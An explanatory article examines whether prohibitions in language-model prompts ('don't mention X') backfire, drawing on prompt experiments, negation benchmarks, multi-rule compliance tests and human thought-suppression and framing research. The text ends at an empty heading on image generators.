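# Does telling a language model to avoid something make it more likely? Prohibitions, priming and positive phrasing

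## What a prohibition in a prompt is and what to compare it with

People steer language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by writing instructions in ordinary prose. Many of these instructions are prohibitions, such as "don't mention our competitors", "don't be preachy" or "don't apologise". A common warning among people who write them is that the forbidden thing then turns up more often, because the model cannot process the instruction without processing the word. People illustrate this warning with the white bear and the pink elephant, which come from experiments on people who tried not to think of something. For a language model, the warning means that a prohibition makes the forbidden thing more probable than some other prompt would, so whether it is true depends on which other prompt the writer could have sent instead.

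### Tokens, system prompts and instruction training

Calvin University's *Introduction to Generative Modeling* defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. Teaching material from Stanford University gives the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, where "Darwin" is the most probable next token once the answer contains "Charles". Any part of the preceding text can shift these probabilities, including a sentence that names a word only to forbid it.

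Much of that preceding text comes from the company that runs the chatbot. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) describes the system prompt as the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user writes anything. These instructions specify the assistant's name and tools, the format of its answers, and what it should refuse.

A model that had only learned to predict documents would treat such instructions as one more document to continue. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good replies, until it is likely to reply as instructed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the goal as a chain of command, in which models follow instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. But models don't follow instructions as reliably as a computer executes code. *Who Controls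 the Conversation?* (2026) cites research in which models follow system prompts unreliably, particularly over many turns, and adds that a prompt has to work within the limits set by training. An instruction changes how likely different replies are, but the size and direction of that change have to be measured.

### Prohibitions and baseline pull

A prohibition is an instruction that tells a model not to say, do or be something. The forbidden item is the word, topic, behaviour or stance that the prohibition names. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts from public software code and found at least one negative instruction in roughly 31% of them, although only 7% of all the instructions were negative. Their examples include "don't make the answers too long" and "Don't translate the text to English. Keep it in Indonesian". The second example also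 states the wanted output, and experiments that combine the two are hard to interpret, as the Pink Elephant study below illustrates.

Some forbidden items were likely to appear anyway and some were not. Baseline pull is how likely the model is to produce the item when the prompt does not name it at all. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gives the notion an exact form under the name "semantic pressure". Take a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France. Rana adds up the probabilities of all the ways to write the target word (capitals or lower case, with or without a leading space) and counts each only to the extent that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" does not pass for "Paris":

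$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt}) \cdot P(\text{word ends} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

The same sum with "Do not use the word 'Paris'" added to the prompt gives $P_1$. The difference $P_0 - P_1$ is how much probability the prohibition removed, and if it is negative, the prohibition added probability. This calculation is impractical for answers longer than a word or two, so experimenters generate many replies and count how many contain the item.

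How much a prohibition can help depends on how likely the model was to mention the item without it. If the chance was 2%, a prohibition can lower it by at most two percentage points but could in principle raise it by 98. If the chance was 95%, a prohibition could lower it by up to 95 points and raise it by at most five. Forbidding something the model was very unlikely to say therefore has almost no possible benefit and some risk, even if the risk is small.

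### Four conditions

A fair test needs four versions of one prompt. Suppose the task is to describe a kitchen and the forbidden item is knives.

| Condition | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Silence | Describe a kitchen. |
| Plain mention | Knives are kitchen tools. Describe a kitchen. |
| Prohibition | Describe a kitchen. Do not mention knives. |
| Positive phrasing | Describe a kitchen. Write only about the furniture and the light. |

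Comparing prohibition with silence gives the practical verdict: did adding the sentence help or hurt? It can't give the reason, because the added sentence does two things at once. It puts the word "knives" into the text, and it forbids knives. The plain-mention condition pulls these apart. Writing $p$ for the rate at which knives appear in the output,

$$p_{\text{prohibition}} - p_{\text{silence}} = (p_{\text{mention}} - p_{\text{silence}}) + (p_{\text{prohibition}} - p_{\text{mention}})$$

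The effect of naming is the change in how likely a model is to produce something when the prompt plainly mentions it rather than leaving it out. If the likelihood rises, this effect is called priming. The effect of forbidding is the further change when the prompt prohibits the thing instead of just mentioning it, and it is called suppression if the likelihood falls. Even when priming is strong, a prohibition makes the thing less likely than silence would, as long as the suppression is larger.

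Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, applied this kind of decomposition to a related problem. When a software agent makes a faulty call to a tool, the surrounding program usually copies the failed call and its error message into the text and asks the model to continue. Gumaan measured how probable the same faulty call then became in six small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and compared three contexts: no record of the call, a record with a neutral acknowledgement, and a record with the error message. In one model, SmolLM2-360M, the log-probability of repeating the call rose by 18.62 nats (units of the natural logarithm), of which the presence of the call accounted for 16.08 and the error message for 2.54. Averaged over the six models, the presence of the call explained 83% of the rise. Without the neutral context, the whole rise would have looked like a failure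 to understand error messages. The design carries over to prohibitions such as "don't mention knives", but the 83% does not, because an error message is not a prohibition and these models are far smaller than the ones in commercial chatbots.

A nearly full comparison exists for prohibitions too. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B matched prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an added sentence about a particular item, such as a white bear. The item appeared in 10.0% of outputs when nothing was added, 48.3% when the prompt asked for it ("Include white bear in the description"), and a reported 0% when the prompt prohibited it ("Do not mention white bear").

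That zero needs correcting because the two researchers dropped outputs that broke the prohibition before they analysed the condition, which left 375 outputs, compared with 408 in the silence condition. If all 33 missing outputs mentioned the item, the true rate was about 8%, still slightly below the rate under silence. Their "include" prompt is a request, so its 48.3% rate combines any effect of naming the item with obedience, and a neutral mention might well have produced a much lower rate. They also added a useful fifth condition, which checks whether any prohibition at all disturbs the output by prohibiting something irrelevant ("Do not mention flowers"), and its rate was 12.3%.

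A positive instruction is hard to match to the prohibition it replaces because it is often longer, puts its key words elsewhere in the sentence, and gives the model information that the prohibition lacked. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) reports that just moving the target to a later position in an affirmative instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 percentage points, so a comparison that doesn't control for word order can mistake its effect for an effect of positive wording.

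### What "it backfired" can mean

A prohibition backfires, in the measurable sense, when it makes the item more likely than it was in the silence condition. People also use the word to mean at least two other things.

Often they mean that the prohibition worked less well than they had hoped. In Rana's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, some words had a baseline pull of 0.8 or higher, meaning they had at least an 80% chance of appearing without a prohibition. When those words were forbidden, they still appeared in 44% of answers. The prohibition therefore removed roughly half of the mentions, although it would look like a failure to someone who read only the answers produced with it.

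Or they remember one failure. Rana found violations in 5% of answers when the baseline pull was low (under 0.2). At that rate, someone who collects twenty answers has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%, of seeing at least one violation, if the answers are independent. A violation is easier to notice and share than a compliant answer, and hardly anyone reruns the prompt without the prohibition to see what the model would have done.

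Published measurements can also mislead if they use the wrong comparison. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) followed a "do not mention" instruction with up to 1,024 tokens of filler text in nine open models, and reported that the forbidden word "rebounds" right after the instruction. Their rebound curves compare the word's probability after a given amount of filler with its average probability after the longest filler. Both prompts contain the prohibition, so a positive value means that the word is more likely soon after the prohibition than long after it. That would also be true if the model were simply more inclined to reuse recent words. A prompt with a thousand tokens of other material is not the original prompt minus the prohibition, though Mann and colleagues may be right that by the end of the filler the instruction has faded and the model's natural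 tendency shows through. A claim of backfire should rest on their second score, which uses a matched context without the instruction.

### The Pink Elephant Problem

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) compared prohibiting a topic with not mentioning it. The paper turned the warning into a research problem called the Pink Elephant Problem, in which a chatbot must avoid one entity or topic, the Pink Elephant, and discuss a related one, the Grey Elephant, instead. In the paper's example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities must not bring up American ones.

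They used GPT-4 to generate about 2,500 such pairs, typically close alternatives or competitors such as Nike and Adidas, and checked them by hand. An open model, StableBeluga2-70B, then wrote dialogues that start near the Grey Elephant and drift until the chatbot mentions the Pink one in its last turn. The resulting set contained 162,000 conversations. For the test, the researchers held back 2% of the data, with pairs that did not appear in the training portion, and had each model write a new reply to the user's final question. They left the Pink Elephant out of the system prompt in the silence condition, and in the prohibition condition they used the prompt to forbid the model to bring it up and to direct the model to respond with something related to the Grey one.

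GPT-4 graded each reply, given the user's question, by judging whether it mentioned the topic directly or indirectly. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 replies without knowing which model had written them or how GPT-4 had graded them. One agreed with GPT-4 on 98.5% of replies and the other on 94.5%, while the two agreed with each other on 95.5%, so GPT-4 was about as consistent as a person applying the same rule.

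| Model | Mention rate, silence | Mention rate, prohibition plus substitute | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 0.33 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.20 |

Castricato and colleagues write that mentioning a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt forbids it. Their results support this for one of the four models. With the prohibition, mentions by OpenHermes-7B, an open model built on Llama 2, rose by a small amount, three points with a stated uncertainty of ±1.3. The prohibition had no measurable effect on the average for the 13B version. With Llama-2-13B-Chat, it worked less well than hoped but did not increase mentions. It eliminated around 60% of GPT-4's mentions, though the model still mentioned the topic in about one reply in eight, often enough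 to produce many anecdotes of failure.

The experiment had no condition that mentioned the item without forbidding it. This matters most for OpenHermes-13B, which scored 0.34 both times. The published rates fit two explanations: the system prompt may have barely affected the model, or naming the item may have raised the rate by, say, twenty points while forbidding it lowered the rate by the same amount. Rewording the instruction to avoid naming the item could help a lot if the two effects cancelled out, but it would not help if the model ignored the instruction.

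The substitute topic also makes the result harder to interpret. The prompt forbade one topic and offered another, so GPT-4's twenty-point improvement may owe as much to the offer as to the prohibition. The offer could also have hurt, since naming Adidas may well make the model more likely to mention Nike. The silence condition didn't always keep the Pink Elephant out of the text either, because the user asks about it outright in some of the test conversations.

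The grading rule raises a smaller doubt. In the paper's example of good behaviour, the chatbot apologises that it cannot answer questions about American universities, which a strict grader could count as a mention of the forbidden topic. A model has no reason to apologise like this when the prompt doesn't mention the topic, so polite refusals may have inflated the count of mentions under prohibition. That could matter because the rise was only three points. It probably doesn't fully explain the OpenHermes result, though, because Castricato and colleagues describe replies in which the untrained models answered the question about the forbidden topic in full and only then apologised for not being allowed to discuss it.

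Castricato and colleagues then trained the models further, using a method they call Direct Principle Feedback. They had StableBeluga2-70B criticise the final reply in each dialogue and rewrite it without the Pink Elephant. They then used direct preference optimisation, a standard technique, to adjust the OpenHermes models so that each rewrite became more probable relative to the original reply. After one pass through the data, the mention rate under the prohibition fell to 0.17 for the 7B model and 0.15 for the 13B model, close to GPT-4's 0.13.

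With no instruction about the topic, both trained models stayed at 0.34. So the training had taught them to follow the instruction, even for pairs that were not in the training data, rather than to avoid these topics in general. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model must mention whatever a prompt forbids. It fits better with the idea that avoiding a topic on instruction is a skill the original OpenHermes models had not learned. However, the training prompts also named a substitute, so part of the skill may be changing the subject on request.

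These results come from models of 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-4 is no longer a strong model. Newer small models can do much better on related tasks. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 4B played the word game Taboo in Italian, and listing the forbidden words in the prompt raised the share of descriptions that followed the rules from 34.0% to 91.2%.

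## Thought suppression and framing in people

The warning about prohibitions combines two ideas about people. The psychologist Daniel Wegner studied what happens when people try not to think about something. The linguist George Lakoff argued that politicians who deny an idea make their audience think of it.

### The white bear experiment

The white bear comes from a story about the young Dostoevsky, who supposedly challenged his brother not to think of one. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues turned the challenge into an experiment in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987). They had 34 students sit alone and say aloud everything that came to mind. Half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. During both tasks, the students rang a bell whenever they said "white bear"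 or thought of one.

The averages below add up bell rings and spoken mentions, counting a ring and a mention together as one.

| Group | While trying not to think of the bear | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed first | 6.30 | 22.06 |
| Suppressed second | 7.27 | 16.38 |

Students who tried not to think of the bear still thought of it more than once a minute. When they later tried to think of it, they did so about a third more often than students who had not suppressed the thought first. Psychologists call this increase the rebound effect.

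Every student in the experiment heard about white bears, so there was no comparison group that heard nothing about them. A student in such a group would presumably have thought of a white bear close to zero times in five minutes, so the instruction surely increased such thoughts compared with saying nothing. With a baseline that low, almost any sentence about a white bear would have done the same. Without a group that heard white bears mentioned but wasn't told to suppress the thought, nobody can tell whether the words "try not to" made the thoughts more or less frequent.

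Wegner and colleagues attributed the rebound to the way people distract themselves. Someone who knows only what to avoid looks at the light switch, then at something else, and comes to link each object with the bear. When the ban ends, those objects bring the bear to mind. To test this, they told one group in a second experiment to think of a red Volkswagen whenever they thought of the bear. When later asked to think of the bear, that group averaged 21.00 thoughts of it, compared with 34.05 for students who had suppressed the thought without a substitute.

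Being told to think of the Volkswagen did not reliably help people while they were suppressing the thought. The averages were 5.94 with the Volkswagen and 9.17 without it, a difference that could be due to chance with groups of 17. A chatbot has to avoid the item while the prohibition is in force, so this experiment gives little support to the advice to name a substitute.

### Ironic processes and mental load

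Wegner later proposed a more general theory in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), in which suppressing a thought involves two simultaneous processes. The operating process is an effortful search for other things to think about. The monitoring process automatically looks for the forbidden thought, to check whether the search needs to continue. The search usually has the stronger effect. But stress, hurry or a second task leaves less mental capacity for it, while the monitoring process needs little capacity and continues, so the forbidden thought comes to mind more easily. The theory therefore predicts that suppression backfires when people are stressed, rushed or distracted, but works otherwise.

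In *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (2009), Wegner describes a word-association task whose results fit this prediction. Under time pressure, people who were trying to suppress a word blurted it out more often than people who were trying to concentrate on it. Wegner also writes that ironic effects are often small and that experimenters often need artificial mental load or time pressure to produce them.

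Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 31 studies comparing people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it. They measured the difference in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning that the suppressors had more of the thought. During suppression without mental load the difference was −1.38, so suppression worked well. With load it was +0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.61). The rebound afterwards was only 0.19, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero once they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, adds that 46% of the rebound results in that meta-analysis were in the opposite direction.

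The result under load is the best support here for the warning, but it doesn't establish that suppression backfires, because it compares people avoiding a thought with people told to think it. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded experiments whose only control group could think about anything. Load also makes it harder to concentrate on a thought, so part of the +0.34 may come from distracted people in the comparison group failing to do so. Few of the studies used load, and those that found the effect mostly relied on indirect measures such as reaction times.

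Causes other than the monitoring process are also possible. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* argues that switching between tasks can itself disrupt suppression. *Taming the white bear* points to reactance, the urge to resist restrictions on one's freedom, and reports better suppression when there is less pressure to rebel.

Naming a thought may also make it harder to suppress. In the think/no-think design, people learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try to keep the second out of mind. The instruction never names the word to avoid. Niczyporuk reports that people later remember these words less well than words from pairs they learned but did not practise suppressing. With white bear instructions, by contrast, people have to remember the bear to know what to avoid. Niczyporuk suggests that leaving the item unnamed might help, but points out that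 people can also suppress a named thought. The two designs differ in many other ways, including how long people have to suppress each item, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of naming.

The research above concerns thoughts, while a prohibition in a prompt concerns what a model writes. *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* (2006) is more comparable because it tested what people said. Speakers described an object, such as a triangle, to a listener who could not see a second, larger triangle. Saying "the small triangle" would reveal that a larger one existed. Half the time, the experimenters told speakers to conceal the hidden object. According to Wegner, speakers gave it away more often when trying to conceal it. They did so by adding an unnecessary adjective, which could easily be missed in a search for the hidden object's name.

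### Lakoff on negated frames

In *Don't Think of an Elephant!*, a 2004 guide for American progressives, Lakoff describes an exercise from his course at Berkeley. He tells students not to think of an elephant, and writes that he has never found a student who could do it. He argues that every word evokes a frame, or a set of associated ideas. The word "elephant" evokes floppy ears, a trunk and the circus, even after "don't think of".

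Lakoff's political argument concerns phrases such as "tax relief". Relief implies an affliction and a hero who removes it, so the phrase presents taxes as harmful and people who oppose tax cuts as villains. Lakoff argues that Democrats who offered their own version of tax relief had accepted this framing. He advises them not to use their opponents' language, even to argue against it. His best-known example of negation is Richard Nixon, who said "I am not a crook" during the Watergate scandal. Lakoff says this made everybody think of Nixon as a crook.

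Lakoff makes a stronger claim in *Simple Framing* (2006), that evoking a frame also reinforces it. In *Karen Handel’s “I Am Not a Crook Moment”* (2017), he asks why negating an idea so often has the opposite of its intended effect. There is little reason to doubt that people think of elephants when they hear the word, but that doesn't show that a denial makes them more convinced of the thing denied. Nixon's denial is a poor test, because viewers during Watergate had plenty of other reasons to suspect him, and nobody knows what they would have thought if he had kept quiet.

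### What a denial implies

Nixon's sentence may also have hurt him because people seldom deny something that nobody expected. If a landlord remarks that a flat has no rats, the listener wonders why he mentioned them. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason wrote about "contexts of plausible denial", the settings in which a negative sentence sounds natural because someone might have believed the positive one.

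*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same point under the name "licensed negation". A negation is licensed if it counters something the reader already knows or would readily assume. If a story mentions for no apparent reason that a table was "not square", readers may look for a reason and infer that somebody had grounds to think it was square.

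People infer this because someone issued a denial, so the effect differs from priming. Prohibitions also prompt this kind of inference. For example, a new employee who is told "Don't mention the lawsuit" learns that there is a lawsuit and that customers may ask about it. A plain mention of the lawsuit would not imply that anyone wanted it hidden. In a comparison of the four conditions from the previous section, this extra inference would therefore appear as weaker suppression, even if priming stayed the same.

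### Correcting a myth by repeating it

The closest test of Lakoff's stronger claim comes from research on misinformation. To correct a false belief, a writer usually has to repeat it, and people tend to find familiar statements more believable. Some psychologists concluded that a correction could therefore strengthen the false belief, an effect they called the familiarity backfire effect.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, trace the claim that correcting a myth can strengthen belief in it largely to an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. In that study, people read a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they remembered many of the myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine were worse than those of people who had not seen the flyer. Cameron and colleagues later tested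 that flyer against other ways of presenting the same kind of information. After a week, the myths-and-facts version had produced the best results and a facts-only version the worst. Swire and colleagues found that belief in corrected myths stayed below its starting level for up to three weeks, even in elderly people.

Ecker and colleagues then tried the case most favourable to backfire, false claims that their participants were unlikely to have met before. Some people saw nothing, some saw the claims alone, and some saw them only with a red cross and the word "FALSE". These groups match silence, plain mention and denial. Everyone later rated statements that would make sense if the claims were true, on a scale from 0 to 10. Subtracting the average scores separates the effect of naming a claim from the effect of denying it:

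| Test | Naming (mention minus silence) | Denying (denial minus mention) | Total (denial minus silence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, after a week | +0.25 | +0.09 | +0.34 |
| Second experiment, at once | +0.21 | −1.57 | −1.36 |
| Second experiment, after a week | +0.50 | −0.52 | −0.02 |

In the first experiment, with 371 people, there was a small backfire on these ratings but none on direct ratings of belief in the claims (4.38 after silence and 4.39 after denial). The backfire disappeared in the second experiment, which was preregistered and had 939 people. A week after reading, people who had seen only the claims scored half a point higher than people who had seen nothing, and the denial removed that difference. When Ecker and colleagues tested people immediately, the denial far more than offset the effect of naming the claims.

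Other attempts to find a backfire effect have mostly failed. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) could not replicate a 2017 study that had reported the effect for vaccine myths. Prike and colleagues tested denials in ordinary prose, such as a football club chairman saying that a player's absence "was not due to a failed drug test". The denials did not increase belief in the denied cause, either immediately or after a week.

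A third experiment by Prike and colleagues used stories chosen to make readers doubt the correction, and the evidence was mixed. Doubt is a more likely explanation for Nixon's trouble than familiarity, since a man accused of being a crook has an obvious motive to deny it. These experiments are evidence against a general rule that denying something makes people believe it, but none of them measured whether repeated phrases change political values over years, which is closer to what Lakoff had in mind.

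### Where the analogy with models breaks down

A language model runs the same series of calculations for every token, with no separate monitoring process that continues when an effortful search weakens. But the forbidden word remains in the context for the whole reply and can influence every token, whereas a person told not to think of a white bear may forget it for minutes at a time while absorbed in something else. The words "do not mention" also remain in the context, so the persistence of the text does not by itself predict that the prohibition will backfire.

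For a language model, the nearest equivalent to mental load is a long or crowded prompt, such as one with the filler text that Mann and colleagues put after the prohibition in their white bear experiment on models. The other text could weaken the prohibition more than it weakens priming, and the model might then mention the forbidden subject more often than if the prompt had never named it. If so, the cause would be competition between pieces of text, and Wegner's theory could not predict how much text would produce the effect.

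The rebound effect supports the warning even less. It appears in people after the ban ends, while a system prompt usually stays in force throughout a conversation. Reading a prompt also doesn't change a model's trained parameters, so a prohibition can't reinforce a frame across conversations in the way Lakoff describes unless its text carries over.

People in the misinformation experiments had a week to forget that a claim was false. A model has the whole instruction available each time it produces a token, so it is more like the people Ecker and colleagues tested immediately, for whom denial worked best. However, believing a claim is different from mentioning a topic.

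The white bear experiment counted thoughts as well as spoken mentions, whereas users judge a chatbot by its words. Students who suppressed first showed signs of thinking about the bear an average of 6.30 times in five minutes, but 4.71 of these were bell rings without any mention. They said "white bear" only about 1.6 times, even though they were supposed to voice every thought. The bell may have replaced some mentions, but the gap is a reason not to treat an active idea inside a model as proof that the word will appear in its answer.

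Associations and implied expectations are the parts of the analogy most likely to carry over to models. Models learn from human writing, in which related words appear together and people tend to deny things that someone might have believed. A model could therefore associate "elephant" with floppy ears, or infer from "don't mention the lawsuit" that there is a dispute, without anything like an effort to suppress a thought. It could likewise associate "woke" in "don't be woke" with the political argument around that word.

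## Understanding a negation versus obeying a prohibition

A model can draw the right inferences from a prohibition and still break it, because following one requires both understanding and obeying it. Understanding a negation means responding differently to "Madrid is the capital" and "Madrid is not the capital", as their meanings require. Obeying a prohibition means producing text without the forbidden item. Negation tests mostly measure understanding, and the best-known results come from models much weaker than today's. Poor results on these tests therefore don't prove that prohibitions can't work, although people sometimes cite them as proof.

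### Early models that ignored "not"

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested five early language models on sentences with a missing word. BERT-large, a Google model trained to fill such gaps, ranked "fly" first for both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …", with a slightly higher probability for "cannot". In the largest group of facts, adding a negation left the first choice unchanged for 45% of sentences with BERT-large and 89% with one version of another model, ELMo.

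The same paper also tested BERT-large with a misleading word in front of the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can …", and the model then ranked "talk" first. With plausible wrong answers in front, BERT-large lost about 60% of the answers it had previously got right in that group of facts. It still lost 41% when twenty neutral sentences separated the misleading word from the question. The prompts mention a word without prohibiting it, so the test measures priming. These early models were strongly primed by the misleading word and responded little to "not". People who repeat the popular warning assume roughly the same of all language models.

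Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, reversed the instructions of nine standard tasks, for example by asking for "the incorrect answer" instead of the correct one. Larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on the reversed tasks than smaller ones, and so did larger versions of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Most models averaged about 50% across the original and reversed prompts, as one would expect if they treated the two as the same request. Three 13-year-olds who tried a sample of the tasks beat the best method by an average of 31 percentage points.

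Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explained why size could hurt. They wrote negated questions with two options, such as "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of?" with the options "speed" and "force". A model that overlooks the "n't" will choose "force", and it will do so more reliably the more it knows about pedals. A simplified formula captures the argument. Let $a$ be the share of ordinary questions that a model answers correctly, and $u$ the share of negated questions on which it takes the negation into account. If the two are independent, its accuracy on negated questions is

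$$ua + (1-u)(1-a)$$

When $u$ is zero, raising $a$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the accuracy from 40% to 10%. Extra knowledge lowers accuracy when $u$ is below one half and raises it when $u$ is above one half. Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge grew steadily with model size, while the ability to tell negated questions from ordinary ones stayed low and then rose quickly. Three of the four model families they tested got worse with size when they answered directly, but all four improved with size when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

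*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports the same reversal in PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. Accuracy on negated questions fell as the model grew, then recovered, but only to about the level of guessing. When the prompt included a worked example with its reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with size.

By 2025 the trend had reversed, and larger models handled negation better than smaller ones. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, gave models a passage and asked whether a statement followed from it, then asked the same about the negated statement. One of the two must be true and the other false, so the answers should be opposite. On one of their datasets, the smallest Llama 3 model (three billion parameters) gave opposite answers for 68% of the pairs, and the largest (70 billion) for 88%. For Qwen 2.5, the share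 rose from 56% for the smallest model to 88% for the largest.

### Negation tests in 2026

In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues reported a much less flattering result in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and asked them again with a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a correct answer. They then counted how often the model repeated its original answer.

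| Model | Original answer repeated |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

The three Gemma models improved with size, but two commercial models still repeated their original answers in 40% and 52% of cases. In the open models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. Models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, and they failed more often when the answer they tended to give was the wrong one. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" will do well when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but badly when the question is about France.

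These models may understand "not" and still answer such questions wrongly. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a slip and answer the question the user probably meant. Jang and colleagues made this less likely by asking outright for an incorrect answer. The test by Yoon and colleagues also resembles a prohibition in part, because the model has to produce something other than its most probable answer. In the test by Vrabcová and colleagues, it only has to judge a statement. This difference may partly explain why the older Llama and Qwen models look better on the 2025 test than newer models do on the 2026 one.

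Translation is a more natural test, since dropping a "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that multilingual models translate negation robustly. In six open models, changing the internal activity along a single direction could insert or remove a negation, and a direction found in one language worked in others. So these models represent negation, and the representation affects what they write.

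How well models use a negation still depends on its wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content when the negation was expressed by a prefix such as "un-" instead of the word "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under a simple negation and 100% under a compound one. Some of those endorsements could come from a general tendency to agree, so the figures would be easier to interpret next to the rate for the same actions without any negation.

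### Understanding a rule and still breaking it

On the Pink Elephant Problem, GPT-4 was better at recognizing mentions of a forbidden topic than at avoiding them. As a grader, it nearly always agreed with human judges about whether a reply mentioned the topic, but when Castricato and colleagues told it not to mention the topic, it still did so in about one reply in eight.

Writing a reply that avoids a forbidden item is harder than checking a reply for it, because a grader makes one judgement about the finished text, while a writer has to avoid the item at every step. Suppose a model has a 0.05% chance of starting a forbidden mention at each token. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mention in a 300-token reply is $1 - 0.9995^{300}$, or about 14%, even though the model follows the prohibition at nearly every step.

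A model can understand a prohibition and still violate it often. When Rana forbade words that the model was already likely to use, the prohibition still cut mentions roughly in half. A model that had read "do not use the word" as a plain mention would presumably have used those words at least as often as before, so the "not" had an effect, though it was often too weak to prevent the obvious answer. Yoon and colleagues explain repeated answers similarly after examining the internals of several open models.

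Obeying a prohibition doesn't require understanding it. In their tests with the game Taboo, Candussio and colleagues used software to set the probability of the forbidden words to zero at every step. Gemma 3 4B then followed the rules of the game in 98.5% of its descriptions, compared with 91.2% when the prompt only listed the words. A developer can use this kind of filter to keep an exact word out of a chatbot's answers, but it can't enforce a ban on a topic, because the model can discuss the topic in other words.

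### Reasoning first, and following many rules at once

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Candussio and colleagues tested the effect of this reasoning with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With no reasoning and no list of forbidden words, 24.7% of its descriptions happened to follow the rules of Taboo. Listing the forbidden words raised this to 72.2%, and also switching on reasoning raised it to 97.4%. The few remaining violations all used words related to the forbidden ones rather than the words themselves.

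This result counts against the idea that a word's presence in the text is enough to make a model use it. The model could repeat the forbidden words while reasoning, which would put them into its context several more times, yet it used them less in the answer. The comparison probably overstates how much reasoning would help other models, because OpenAI had trained this one to reason and it may perform unusually badly without doing so.

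Taboo has one short list of forbidden words and descriptions of at most 30 words, whereas system prompts often contain many different rules. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 kinds of rule, including avoiding a word, avoiding a letter and writing an exact number of paragraphs. Programs, rather than another language model, checked every answer. With a single rule, the models complied about 71% of the time on average. With eight rules at once, they followed each rule about 41% of the time and all eight together only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, had less than a 50% chance of following every rule once there were seven, and Claude 4.7 Opus once there were six.

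Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, so a model is more likely to break at least one prohibition as the list gets longer. If it obeys each of ten prohibitions 95% of the time, it obeys all ten in about 60% of replies.

Prohibitions on words may hold up better than these averages suggest. With each added rule, rules about structure lost twice as much of their initial success as rules about words, and avoiding a letter was one of three rules whose success barely fell when others were added. Avoiding a letter can still be hard on its own. But a rule that applies to each word in the same way may not require the model to keep track of much else, whereas a paragraph count depends on the whole text.

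In Vasileva's tests, asking models to plan before they wrote did not raise the number of rules they could handle. Letting them correct a finished answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised it by one or two. This fits the Taboo result if models do better when they can draft an answer, notice a forbidden word and replace it, since a plan contains no finished sentences to check.

Vasileva's scoring also separates near misses from complete failures. An essay of 48 words fails a rule that requires 50, but it earns a partial score of about 0.96. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 49% of the individual checks and had an average partial score of 76%. Vasileva treats such a gap as a sign that the model understood the rule but couldn't keep to it. That is plausible for word counts but less so for some other rules, because a writer who never saw the rule could also come close by luck.

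### Image generators

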